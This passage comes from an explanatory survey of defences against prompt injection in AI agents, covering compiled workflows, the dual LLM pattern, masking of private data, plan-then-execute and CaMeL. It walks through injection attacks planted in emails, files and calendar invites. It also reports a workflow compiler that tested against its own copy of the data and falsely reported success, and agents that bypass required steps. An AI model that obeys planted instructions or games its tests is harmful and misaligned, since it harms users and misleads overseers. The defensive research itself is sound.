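The second test of Compiled AI was closer to office work and used 5,680 invoices with poor scans and widely varying layouts. The key fields included the invoice number, date and total, and the line items were the individual goods or services billed.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code with fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
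| Compiled workflow with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| AutoGen, an agent framework | 77.8% | 78.9% |

The compiled workflow did no better than a direct call on key fields, which is unsurprising because the same model read the invoices in both. It did better on line items, possibly because it retried whenever an answer didn't fit the required format. Retries also made some runs slow. The median time was 2.7 seconds, but the mean was 10.3 seconds and the slowest run took three minutes.

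One key field in five was still wrong, so a payment workflow built on these readings would need checks beyond format, such as comparing the total with the purchase order.

### Flaws that pass the checks

The paper's abstract reports 96.7% accuracy on prompt injection, but this measures how accurately a detector classified 30 inputs, not how often an attack on a compiled workflow would fail. The scanner for flawed code matters more to this design, and it missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable samples. A third safeguard, meant to spot leaked prompts, caught only 12.5% of leaks in a simulation, a result the authors attribute to the test method. The repository lists an 87.5% "success rate" for the same safeguard. Five of the nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, which sells this kind of automation.

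A flaw in approved code affects every run that reaches it. Suppose the refund workflow checks for earlier refunds marked "paid" but not those marked "pending". An agent might make this mistake occasionally, but the workflow will make it every time a customer writes twice before the bank finishes processing the first refund. But a repeated error is easier to trace, and correcting the code fixes it for everyone.

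Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, found a similar flaw in a customer service procedure, which led models to classify cases as needing escalation before considering whether they were already resolved. In pilot runs, models were 14 percentage points less accurate when they received this procedure one step at a time than when they received it all at once. The cause was visible in the records of each step, and an AI optimiser reordered the procedure within a minute, which cut the gap to four points.

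The model that writes a workflow can also undermine the checks. In an early experiment at Alicante, the compiler built a copy of the musicians it had seen in the recordings, ran its workflow against the copy and reported success. Another compiled workflow made all the right changes but never signalled to the system that the task was complete. The researchers fixed both problems by tightening the written specification. They also kept the final test cases hidden from the compiler, as a company checking generated workflows needs to do.

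Sometimes the safest result is no workflow. *TraceCompiler* (García-Carrasco et al., 2026) includes a case in which its system refused to compile one, as it does when the recordings don't fully determine an irreversible action.

### Why a prompt cannot enforce a required step

A developer could skip compilation and put the procedure in the model's prompt. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prompt can never guarantee that a required step runs. A model samples its output, including its choice of next step, from a probability distribution. An instruction such as "always check for an earlier refund" makes the check more likely, but the model can still omit it.

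Their example is summarising eight web pages. A model running the process might fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, while a loop in code will go through all eight. They accept that better prompts, retries and stronger models reduce errors, but none of these guarantees that the model will choose the right step. Forcing the model's output into a valid format doesn't either, because a well-formed request can still be for the wrong step. They raise the same objection to plans that a model writes anew for each request.

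Agents commonly fail by skipping steps. Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns* reports that agents at Vivint, a home security company, did not consistently send customer satisfaction surveys, so Salesforce replaced the model's decision with a fixed trigger. *MANTRA* (2026) tested how well six models followed written procedures and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, the agent had skipped a required tool call or a step that an ordering rule depended on.

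An agent can bypass a procedure and still give the correct answer. Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four models on procedures from 13 business domains. In the domain of verifying business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure. An ordinary task completion rate would count these runs as successes.

When a server released the procedure one step at a time, that share fell to between 0% and 8%. However, the server moved on once the model reported finishing a step, which does not prove that the step ran. The study also counted a run as following the procedure if it used at least half the expected tools. When the researchers required all the expected tools, two of the stronger models did worse with step-by-step delivery. The method also cost two to three times as much, and the three more capable models gave fewer correct answers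 overall.

Qi and colleagues therefore have the code run the required steps and call the model only where a step needs judgement. Their agent, which operates a computer through its screen, succeeded 80.0% of the time on tasks spanning several applications, compared with 60.2% for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a conventional setup. The two setups differ in more than what controls the steps, so the gain may have other causes.

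Their guarantee covers only the steps that must happen. Within each call, the model may use any tool the task requires, so a refund agent built this way would always check for an earlier refund but could still make an unwanted payment. A bounded call that returns only data prevents the model from making such a payment itself.

Other researchers leave the model in control of the workflow. *MENTOR* (2026) checks each tool call the agent proposes against formal requirements and steers the agent towards any required steps it has not yet taken. It clearly outperformed unprotected agents on three benchmarks. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) does the opposite of Qi and colleagues: it trains the procedure into the model and removes the external workflow. This may keep running costs low, but the procedure becomes a learned tendency, so Qi and colleagues' objection applies in full.

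### Whether models should reason at run time

Alan Trefler, the founder and chief executive of Pegasystems, is the best-known opponent of letting models improvise in live business processes. O'Donnell (2025), in *Pega CEO*, reports the strictest version of his view, that companies should use generative AI only at design time. Trefler's own article in SiliconANGLE, *Why your agentic AI strategy is backwards (and how to fix it)* (2025), is less strict. He wants "reasoning AI" to help people design workflows, and "semantic AI" to work out what a customer wants and choose an approved workflow. A model can therefore still interpret requests at run time, as in the action-selector pattern.

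He gives the example of two mortgage applicants with similar finances. A model that evaluates each application from scratch might approve one and reject the other, which could be unfair and unlawful. A fixed workflow would treat them alike, but an unfair rule would treat every such applicant unfairly.

In Computer Weekly's *Pegasystems CEO and founder Alan Trefler on AI agent ‘madness’*, Trefler calls the idea of running thousands of agents "madness" and objects to the cost of working out the same steps again for every request. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells the workflows he recommends.

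Independent analysts support a narrower version of Trefler's claim. Neil Ward-Dutton of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that Trefler was right about high-volume, business-critical work such as checking eligibility for insurance claims, but thought agents would be fine for building marketing campaigns or checking that an online catalogue is up to date. He also said that Pegasystems' rivals now combine agents with fixed rules, as Salesforce does with Agent Script. TechTarget's *Pegasystems expands agentic AI for business automation* quotes Predrag Jakovljevic of Technology Evaluation Centers, who considers predictable agents particularly important in highly regulated industries.

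Flexibility is most valuable when nobody knows the right steps in advance. Qi and colleagues concede that open-ended research may go better when a model chooses the steps. Too much control can also hurt performance on known procedures if they have many branches. In Schabert and Peters' trials, giving models the procedure one step at a time lowered their accuracy in classifying videos by 21.6 percentage points, because they could not look ahead.

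*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, that starts with flexible agents and turns more of the process into fixed steps as evidence accumulates. It handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident, and a person must approve any change it proposes. After at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in 90% of them, the procedure can become a hybrid, in which the steps are fixed and a model only interprets information. After 50 more successful runs and a human review, it can become ordinary code.

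Over eight months, the share of runs handled entirely by code rose from zero to about 45%. Hybrids handled another 30% and agents the rest. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. These figures come from one company, without a control group. The approach also depends on incidents that recur.

One of the fixed workflows stopped working when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system automatically turned it back into a hybrid so that a model could read the new format, and restored the fixed version after a series of successful runs. The fault was easy to detect because the code could not read the output. If the update had put a different number in the same place, the workflow could have kept running on the wrong data until a test failed or a person noticed.

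## Keeping data hidden from the model that chooses actions

Fixed lists and compiled workflows suit requests that somebody anticipated. For other requests, a model has to choose the steps at run time, and in an ordinary agent the same model also reads emails and web pages that may contain planted instructions. A designer can instead hide this untrusted data from the model that chooses actions and have a second model, which cannot act, read it.

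### The dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The planning model, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. Designers should expect that it could "go rogue at any moment". The executor, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools, calls both models and passes data between them.

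The executor gives the planning model a variable name in place of each piece of untrusted data. In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of her latest email:

1. The planning model requests the latest email, to be stored as `$VAR1`.
2. The executor fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
3. The planning model requests a call to the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarize this: $VAR1".
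4. The executor replaces the name with the email's text and runs the call. It stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
5. The planning model requests that the user be shown `$VAR2`, and the executor fills in the text.

An instruction planted in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches a model that has tools. The summary also has to stay hidden from the model that chooses actions, because a malicious email can make the quarantined model repeat the instruction in its output.

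Some systems described as "dual-LLM" lack this safeguard. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planning model reads the summary. The quarantined model's prompt warns it about hostile instructions and tells it to copy only plain facts, such as filenames and numbers, word for word. This filter fails whenever an attack gets the quarantined model to ignore its prompt. Test results for this variant are therefore weak evidence about how well Willison's design works.

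Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant more complicated to build, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planning model undoes the protection. An attacker can also target the user. For example, the attacker could manipulate a summary to trick her into copying scrambled text that contains her private data and pasting it into a form on the attacker's website.

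### Variable passing in the refund case

Costa and colleagues express the idea as an algorithm. Their variable-passing planner keeps a conversation history $h$, which the model reads, and a separate memory $mem$, which the model does not. When a tool returns a value $v$, the planner creates an unused name $x$ and updates both:

$$h' = h \triangleright \mathsf{Tool}\ x \qquad mem' = mem[x \mapsto v]$$

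The history receives only the variable's name, while the memory links that name to the value. When the model later requests a tool call, the planner replaces each variable name in the arguments with its stored value and leaves ordinary arguments unchanged, so the tool runs on the real data. The software can also restrict the model's output so that the model can use only variable names that exist. The quarantined model is also a tool, and its answers go into new variables.

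In the kettle refund example, suppose the retailer's standing instructions tell the agent to deal with each incoming email, and its tools include the refund workflow.

1. The planning model requests the next email. The executor stores the text as `$EMAIL` and the sender's address as `$SENDER`.
2. The planning model asks for `$EMAIL` to be sorted into one of five categories: refund, exchange, delivery, complaint or other. The quarantined model answers "refund". The executor checks that this is one of the five and shows it to the planning model.
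3. The planning model requests the order number from `$EMAIL`. The quarantined model extracts it, and the executor stores it as `$ORDER`.
4. The planning model requests `refund_order($ORDER, $SENDER)`. The executor fills in 4417 and the address, runs the workflow's checks, takes the amount and account from the shop's records, and pays £40.
5. The planning model requests a standard confirmation to `$SENDER`, and the executor sends it.

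| Component | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, variable names, the word "refund" | Request tool calls |
| Quarantined model | The whole email, including any planted sentence | Return a category and an order number |
| Executor | The email, order record, bank details and credentials | Run the approved steps |

A planted sentence could still make the quarantined model return the wrong category or order number. The refund workflow limits the damage because it pays only refunds the shop already owes.

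With a less restricted payment tool, separating the models would not be enough. Suppose the planning model's plan was to extract the account number and the amount from the email, store them as `$ACCOUNT` and `$AMOUNT`, and call `pay($ACCOUNT, $AMOUNT)`. The attacker's sentence would supply both values, and the executor would send £400 to the attacker even though the sentence never reached the planning model.

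*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of the same weakness. A quarantined model with access to private notes drafts a reply to an email. An injected instruction makes it quote the notes in the reply, which the system then sends as planned. The attack adds no tool call, so the separation doesn't stop it. Willison later acknowledged this flaw and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also checks where each piece of data may go.

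### How narrow outputs limit an attacker

In step 2 of the refund, the planning model does read something the quarantined model produced. Willison's pattern allows this when the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and code has confirmed that it does. An output with $n$ possible values can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information, which gives the following limits:

| Output | Possible values | Most it can carry |
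|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of five categories | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A four-digit order number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| 200 characters of lower-case letters and spaces | $27^{200}$ | 951 bits |

An attacker who controls the email can choose among the five categories but cannot add a sixth. Free text can contain a complete instruction, such as a request to pay £400 to a given account, and the planning model might follow it.

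*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design that passes integers and yes-or-no answers, but no free text, to the model with tools, on the grounds that an integer cannot express a command. This is a safe assumption for a four-digit number, but a very long integer could encode a sentence, so designers should also limit the length of integers.

Short text falls in between. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that works with other people's software. A quarantined model reads the code and documentation and converts them into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The researchers think an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion, but it is still possible because a name like `ignore_rules_and_delete_files` would fit.

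Even a one-bit answer can cause serious harm. A single yes or no can decide whether a shop pays out £10,000, and an agent that asks many questions about the same document gives the attacker another bit of influence each time. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data influence a consequential action, because the answer carries only one bit. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes, they did not use this exception in their own evaluation, so their results don't show how safe it is.

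### A separate model call for each document

Narrow outputs are especially useful when an agent must read many documents. The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of spreading large computations over many computers, in which a "map" step processes each item separately and a "reduce" step combines the results.

In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find the files that contain this month's invoices and email the information to the accounting department. If one model read all the files and also had the email tool, instructions in a malicious file could make it collect other documents and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate call to a quarantined model reads each file and outputs only "yes" or "no" for whether it contains an invoice. The software gathers the files marked "yes", and another model arranges the email. That model must not read the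 files themselves, because injected instructions could then reach it.

A malicious file can now only get itself marked as an invoice, which the attacker could have achieved by submitting an ordinary-looking invoice.

Reading each file in a separate call is as important as keeping the answers narrow. If one call read every file and returned a list of yes-or-no answers, a single malicious file could change the answers for all the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an assistant that ranks job applicants. Each call reads one CV and converts it into fixed fields, such as years of experience. An applicant can plant text that inflates her own figures, but she cannot lower a rival's.

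A proposed file assistant carries out requests such as collecting every PDF about tax in a folder named Taxes. An attacker may control both the contents and the name of a file. A quarantined model call reads each file and returns either a yes-or-no answer or a category from a list, and the planning model arranges the moves without reading any contents. The planning model should also refer to the files by number, because a filename can contain an instruction.

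The remaining risk is that a malicious file's contents cause it to be moved or copied to the wrong place. A forged invoice might end up in the Taxes folder, where the user would be more inclined to trust it. This matters little if she checks the folder before using it, but much more if the folder is shared with her accountant or if one of the categories is "delete".

Some tasks also resist being split up. To find contradictions between two contracts, for example, a model has to read both together.

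### Data hidden from one model or from all of them

The dual LLM pattern hides data from the planning model to stop planted instructions from reaching it, but this does not make the data private. In the refund case, the quarantined model reads everything the customer wrote, perhaps including her address or details about her health. If the shop uses a model hosted by an outside provider, the provider receives it too. Running the quarantined model on the shop's own computers would prevent this, though a manipulated model could still put sensitive data into a draft that the agent later sends.

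Hiding data from every model is a stronger measure. In the refund workflow, for example, the executor takes the customer's bank details from the original payment and never puts them in a prompt. This is possible only when no step needs a model to interpret the data.

Keeping credentials in the executor protects the bank password or key, but not the records it gives access to. An executor that never reveals the password can still paste a full account statement into a model's prompt.

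Credentials can also reach a model by accident. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that ran a routine debugging command that lists a computer's running programs. The list included each program's full launch command, one of which contained a secret key for a cloud service. The agent's software added the list to the conversation and sent it to the model provider again on every later turn. Providers may retain or cache such conversations, and in 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The executor therefore has to check what tools return as well as what the model requests.

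### How often masking fails

When a model has to read a document but does not need the personal data in it, software can mask that data before sending the document to the model. One-way masking deletes each sensitive value or replaces it with a label. Reversible masking, also called pseudonymisation or tokenisation, replaces each value with a placeholder such as `[PERSON_1]`, keeps the original in a local table and restores it in the model's answer. Reversible masking resembles variable passing, but the model still reads the surrounding text, so masking does not protect it from instructions planted there.

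Masking works only if the software finds every value. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five existing tools on artificial contracts, letters and medical summaries, 1,000 in Russian and 1,000 in UK English. The best tool for English hid 95.4% of identifiers, such as health service and bank card numbers, and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations. But it left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the English documents, and the best tool for Russian did so in 61% of the Russian ones.

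Much of the gap comes from the number of values in a document. The English documents contained about 26 each. If a tool hid each value with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.99^{26} \approx 23\%.$$

To get this below 2%, the tool would have to hide more than 99.9% of values. The best English tool leaked a value in 38% of clean documents and 86% of those with typing errors and unusual number formats.

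Beskorovainyi also built a tool that combines two of the existing ones with extra rules, and it left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of English and 0.3% of Russian documents. However, the same program generated both the test documents and those used to develop the tool, and none of the test documents were real. Restoring the values also caused errors. Russian names change their endings with grammatical case, and the tool correctly restored only 94.6% of the name placeholders in the models' answers.

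Even perfect masking of names and numbers leaves clues in the rest of the text. In *PrivScope*, Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 100 tasks in which software on a user's device asked a cloud model to find a medical provider. An attacker model that tried to work out the private details behind each request recovered 64.3% of them from unprotected requests and 29.3% from requests masked by Presidio, a widely used tool. Presidio also removed details that the search needed, and task success with GPT-4o-mini fell from 87% to 73%.

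The paper's own system, PrivScope, sends only the information the search needs and makes it less exact, for example by giving a neighbourhood instead of an address. The attacker model recovered 23.1% of the details, and task success was 82%. But 88% of the requests still revealed at least one sensitive fact.

*CAMP* (2026) points out that masking each message in a conversation separately misses personal information that builds up over time. A user might mention her job, her town and a rare illness in three different messages that could identify her only when combined.

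Agents often need the masked values later for a tool call. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to query hospital records. In the reversible version, local software restores a patient's identifier just before the program runs and masks the result before the model reads it. The ranges below cover two remote models.

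| Treatment of private values | Runs that exposed a value | Runs whose program executed |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 78.5% | 94.5–97.8% |
| One-way masking | 0–0.3% | 44.8–59.3% |
| Reversible masking | 0.5–1.0% | 87.5–92.3% |

The reversible version replaced only the sensitive words within each field. On a second task, based on shopping searches, this exposed a value in 7% to 12% of runs. Replacing whole fields cut that to 0.7%, but the agents then answered only 52% and 6% of the hospital questions correctly, compared with 84% and 77% when they could read the rest of each field.

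Xia and Park found an even larger effect in tasks that involved files and commands. When software replaced each file location with a generic label such as `PATH`, four models each completed only 2.5% of 200 tasks. Their own system, SlotGuard, keeps the useful structure by turning `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. It also hid all 852 credentials that the researchers had planted in a separate set of artificial conversations. However, the provider can still tell from the structure that the user has a sensitive PDF in a legal folder.

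### Tasks that depend on hidden data

Some tasks cannot be done unless the planning model learns something about the data. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let $D$ be the set of states the data might be in, and let $\llbracket t \rrbracket\, d$ be the set of action sequences that complete task $t$ when the data is in state $d$. Leaving out queries to the model, a task is data-independent if

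$$\bigcap_{d \in D} (\llbracket t \rrbracket\, d)_{|\neg \mathsf{Query}} \neq \varnothing.$$

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls, with its final response, works for all possible data.

The task "Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent because the agent can read the emails into a variable and send the variable. The task stays data-independent if the user wants a summary, because a quarantined model can write the summary into another variable.

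The task "If one of my top three emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent because the emails determine whether the right action is to add a calendar entry or do nothing. The system can handle this task by letting the planning model read only a narrow output from the quarantined model, a yes or no on whether there is a meeting request. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can cause a false calendar entry and choose its details, but cannot make the system send a payment instead.

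A request such as "read this letter and do what it asks" is harder. If the designer can list the possible actions, the quarantined model can choose among them. Otherwise, the letter's instructions have to reach the planning model in some form, which the pattern forbids. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also concludes that the dual LLM pattern cannot handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

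How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

They also measured how hiding all data from the planner affected task completion, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Their strictest planner had no quarantined model and no way to look inside a variable. Compared with an unrestricted agent, its task completion rate fell from 75% to 48% in office work, from 70% to 43% in travel, from 99% to 57% in banking and from 93% to 38% in Slack. However, it blocked every attack. AgentDojo recorded 12 successful attacks against it, but the researchers inspected them and found that none was genuine, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unrestricted agent. The strictest planner is therefore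 an exception to their general finding that agents without rule checks let attacks through.

The completion rates overstate what the strict planner can do. It completed some tasks by guessing at data it could not read, and others because the correct response was to do nothing. Some failures, however, came from the model rather than the restriction on data. The researchers' fuller system, FIDES, adds a quarantined model and labels on the data. In FIDES, GPT-4o often confused variable names, while the stronger reasoning model o1 used the variables better. A more capable model can reduce such mistakes, but it still has to guess on a data-dependent task if it learns nothing about the data.

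## Fixing a plan for each request before outside data is read

In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model chooses one step at a time and may see narrow answers drawn from untrusted data along the way. In a stricter design, the model writes a complete plan from the user's request and then has no further role. The executor reads outside data only while carrying out that plan.

### Two tool calls and one blank

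Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this pattern plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The model responds with two tool calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The executor reads the calendar, puts the result in the blank and sends the email. Outsiders can get text into the calendar by sending the user an invitation. An invitation containing an instruction to forward the user's inbox could cause an ordinary agent to make a third tool call. This executor runs only the two calls in the plan, and the plan already contains the recipient's address. The invitation can still change the message. If a model turns the calendar entries into readable text, a planted instruction could make it write something else, such as a request that John Doe approve an invoice.

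*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds an optional verifier, which can be a person, a second model or a rule-based program, to inspect the plan before the first step. The paper also allows a small model to carry out the steps, but the software should give that model only the tools the current step needs, so that a step for adding up costs cannot send email.

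The software also has to enforce the plan. Some agents write a plan and keep it in the prompt as a reminder, but the model still selects each action in the ordinary loop. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that such agents often departed from their plans, for instance by skipping steps. On one benchmark, they departed more often when the plans were longer.

Plan-then-execute depends on the request itself being trustworthy. The kettle retailer cannot let a customer's email determine the plan, because the email comes from a stranger. The plan has to come from the retailer's standing instructions, so it would be the same for every email, and the retailer might as well write it once as a workflow. Planning each request separately is more useful when trusted users ask for many different things.

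### What control-flow integrity guarantees

A program's control flow is the order in which it runs its steps, including the branches it takes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan derived from the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add new ones.

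In symbols, let $u$ be the trusted instruction and $d$ the data that the tools return. The planning model produces a plan $p_u$ from $u$ alone, and $p_u(d)$ is the sequence of tools that runs. If $D$ is the set of all possible data, an attacker who controls everything the agent reads can still only obtain a sequence from

$$S_u = \{\, p_u(d) : d \in D \,\}.$$

For the schedule request, this set contains one sequence. A plan with $k$ yes-or-no branches in a row can have up to $2^k$ sequences. Control-flow integrity does not ensure that every sequence is safe, and it does not restrict the arguments of the tool calls.

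An attacker can do harm even when the plan is fixed. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan to find a company's latest report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can get a phishing message sent to the chief executive without altering the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

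Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, call this kind of attack outcome manipulation. In their example, a shopping agent makes a purchase, as it was supposed to, but a dishonest seller's text gets it to buy a counterfeit instead of the product the user wanted.

### When results cannot change the plan

Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less useful if early results should affect later steps. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But the plan must be flexible. If a user asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators about her holiday, the plan must include a loop over a list of people the assistant has not yet identified.

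Asking an agent to send the information requested in an email is riskier. The steps are fixed, but the email determines what the agent searches for, so an instruction hidden in it could widen the search to confidential material.

A fixed plan is more limiting for database questions. If an analyst asks which of two products has the better sales outlook, an ordinary agent would run a query, look at the result and adjust the query until it had enough data. With a fixed plan, the model can write a query and the code to chart its result, but it doesn't see the result, so it can't correct the query if half the year is missing. In exchange, instructions planted in the database never reach a model.

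Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, consider fixed plans too brittle for general-purpose agents, even when nobody is attacking. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has retired the address in the plan and returns the error "410 Gone" however often the agent repeats the call. In another, an agent has to fix failing software tests, and each failure determines what to try next. The planner can write branches for a few foreseeable errors, but not for every possible bug.

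Few tasks in the usual benchmarks require an agent to change its plan or policy. Xiang and colleagues report only six among AgentDojo's 97 tasks. An earlier analysis cited by Chow and colleagues found none in WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. It classified 81% of the tasks as achievable with ordinary code and 19% as also needing a model to interpret text. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well fixed plans would handle debugging or open-ended research.

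A task can be data-dependent, in Costa and colleagues' sense, without needing a new plan. If the planner can foresee the alternatives, it can include a branch for each. Replanning is necessary only when the data requires a step that the planner did not foresee.

Xiang and colleagues would let agents change their plans if a model approves each change. The model would see only a structured description of the change, not the web page or email that prompted it. They accept that a model's judgement cannot give a complete guarantee. They aim to keep agents useful while making simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones take more effort.

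### CaMeL and plans written as programs

A list of tool calls cannot express loops or branches, but a program can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the stronger version code-then-execute. For the request to add any meeting proposed in the latest three emails to a calendar, a simplified program might be:

```
for email in get_emails(limit=3):
    answer = quarantined_model("Is this a meeting request? When?", email)
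    if answer.is_request:
        create_event(answer.title, answer.time)
```

As in the dual LLM pattern, the worst that a malicious email can cause is a false calendar entry.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is the best-known system of this kind. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python that excludes features such as open-ended loops. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes every tool call. The program calls the quarantined model as a function that returns structured data, such as a name or a date, and the planning model never receives the result.

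CaMeL also addresses attacks that work through the arguments of tool calls. Its interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before a tool call runs. For example, a policy can stop the agent from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. This rate depends on how well the planning model writes programs for data it has not seen. CaMeL's security argument does not rely on a model's ability to resist planted instructions.

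### Writing programs for websites

A planner can write such a program only if it knows what each tool does. Websites seldom document everything their users can do, and what a click does depends on the page. In Baya, the web agent that Chow and colleagues built, people first write a catalogue of operations for each site, listing every operation's arguments, preconditions, effects and possible errors. If the site has no programming interface for an action, a prewritten script performs it through the web page.

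For each request, a coding agent with no network access writes a Python program using this catalogue and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process with the user's credentials then runs the program on the live site.

Baya allows limited replanning. If a program fails, the coding agent can revise it up to three times, but it receives only the old program and an error report, such as a message that "category" is not a valid filter. The designers require that error reports contain no text from the site's users. The protection depends on this rule, because a report that repeated part of a customer review would give an attacker a way to influence the coding agent. Replanning would let Baya correct a wrong argument, but it could recover from the "410 Gone" error only if the catalogue already listed the replacement service.

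On 581 WebArena tasks, Baya's average completion rate across three models was 77.8%, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent with a browser and the same descriptions of the sites' operations, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. Baya's lead over the better ordinary agent ranged from 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Luna, that agent did better than Baya on both shopping sites. One reason may be that some tasks are easier through the page itself. For example, a shopper can repeat an order with one button, while a program may have to rebuild the basket, address and payment details.

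With Claude Sonnet 4.6, plans written as Python programs averaged 82.4% across the four sites, compared with 66.9% for plans written as structured lists of operations. The lists could also include conditions and loops, so the gain probably came from Python's greater flexibility in sorting, filtering and combining data.

Del Rosario and colleagues expect fixed plans to save money because the expensive model runs once instead of before every action. But Baya cost about twice as much per task as the ordinary agent given the same site descriptions ($0.70 against $0.34) and took 327 seconds instead of 87, because it wrote and tested a new program each time. Reusing programs for common requests would reduce both differences.

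None of the 84 attacks in a security test called WASP got Baya to take a step towards the attacker's goal. The ordinary agents took such a step in 16.2% of cases with site descriptions and 25.5% without them. Even against these agents, attacks achieved their final goal in only one of 12 combinations of agent, model and site, where 5.6% succeeded. The test therefore shows that Baya blocks the early steps of an attack, but too few attacks succeeded to measure well how much completed harm it prevents.

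### Checking a plan before it runs

A system can check a written plan as a whole before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they may stop a bad plan only after the agent has carried out most of it. They are also poorly suited to enforcing rules that require a later step. For example, a company might require its agent to resolve or escalate every security incident it opens. If the agent opens an incident and then stops, no individual call breaks the rule.

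CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks such rules in advance:

1. Software breaks CaMeL's program into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It builds a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible moves between them. Each point records which tools have run and which arguments came from untrusted data.
3. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a map, tests the rules.
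4. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and revises the plan.

The rules use a notation called computation tree logic. In it, $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". The incident rule becomes

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{open} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\text{resolve} \lor \text{escalate})\big).$$

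If a plan passes, no path in the map breaks the rule. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes each can be true or false every time it is checked. This can make it reject a safe plan. Suppose a program requests approval if an alert is severe, and later disconnects a computer if the same alert is severe. The map would include an impossible path on which the program skips the approval but disconnects the computer.

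The proof also covers only what the rule states. One rule is described as requiring human approval before strong action, but it only checks that the plan has called the tool for requesting approval. The researchers' example of a safe plan requests approval and then disconnects the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. This plan is safe only if the approval tool stops the program when approval is denied.

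CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies the researchers tried to reproduce. Most of the other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a file, so CaMeL still has to check them then. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 and blocking 17.

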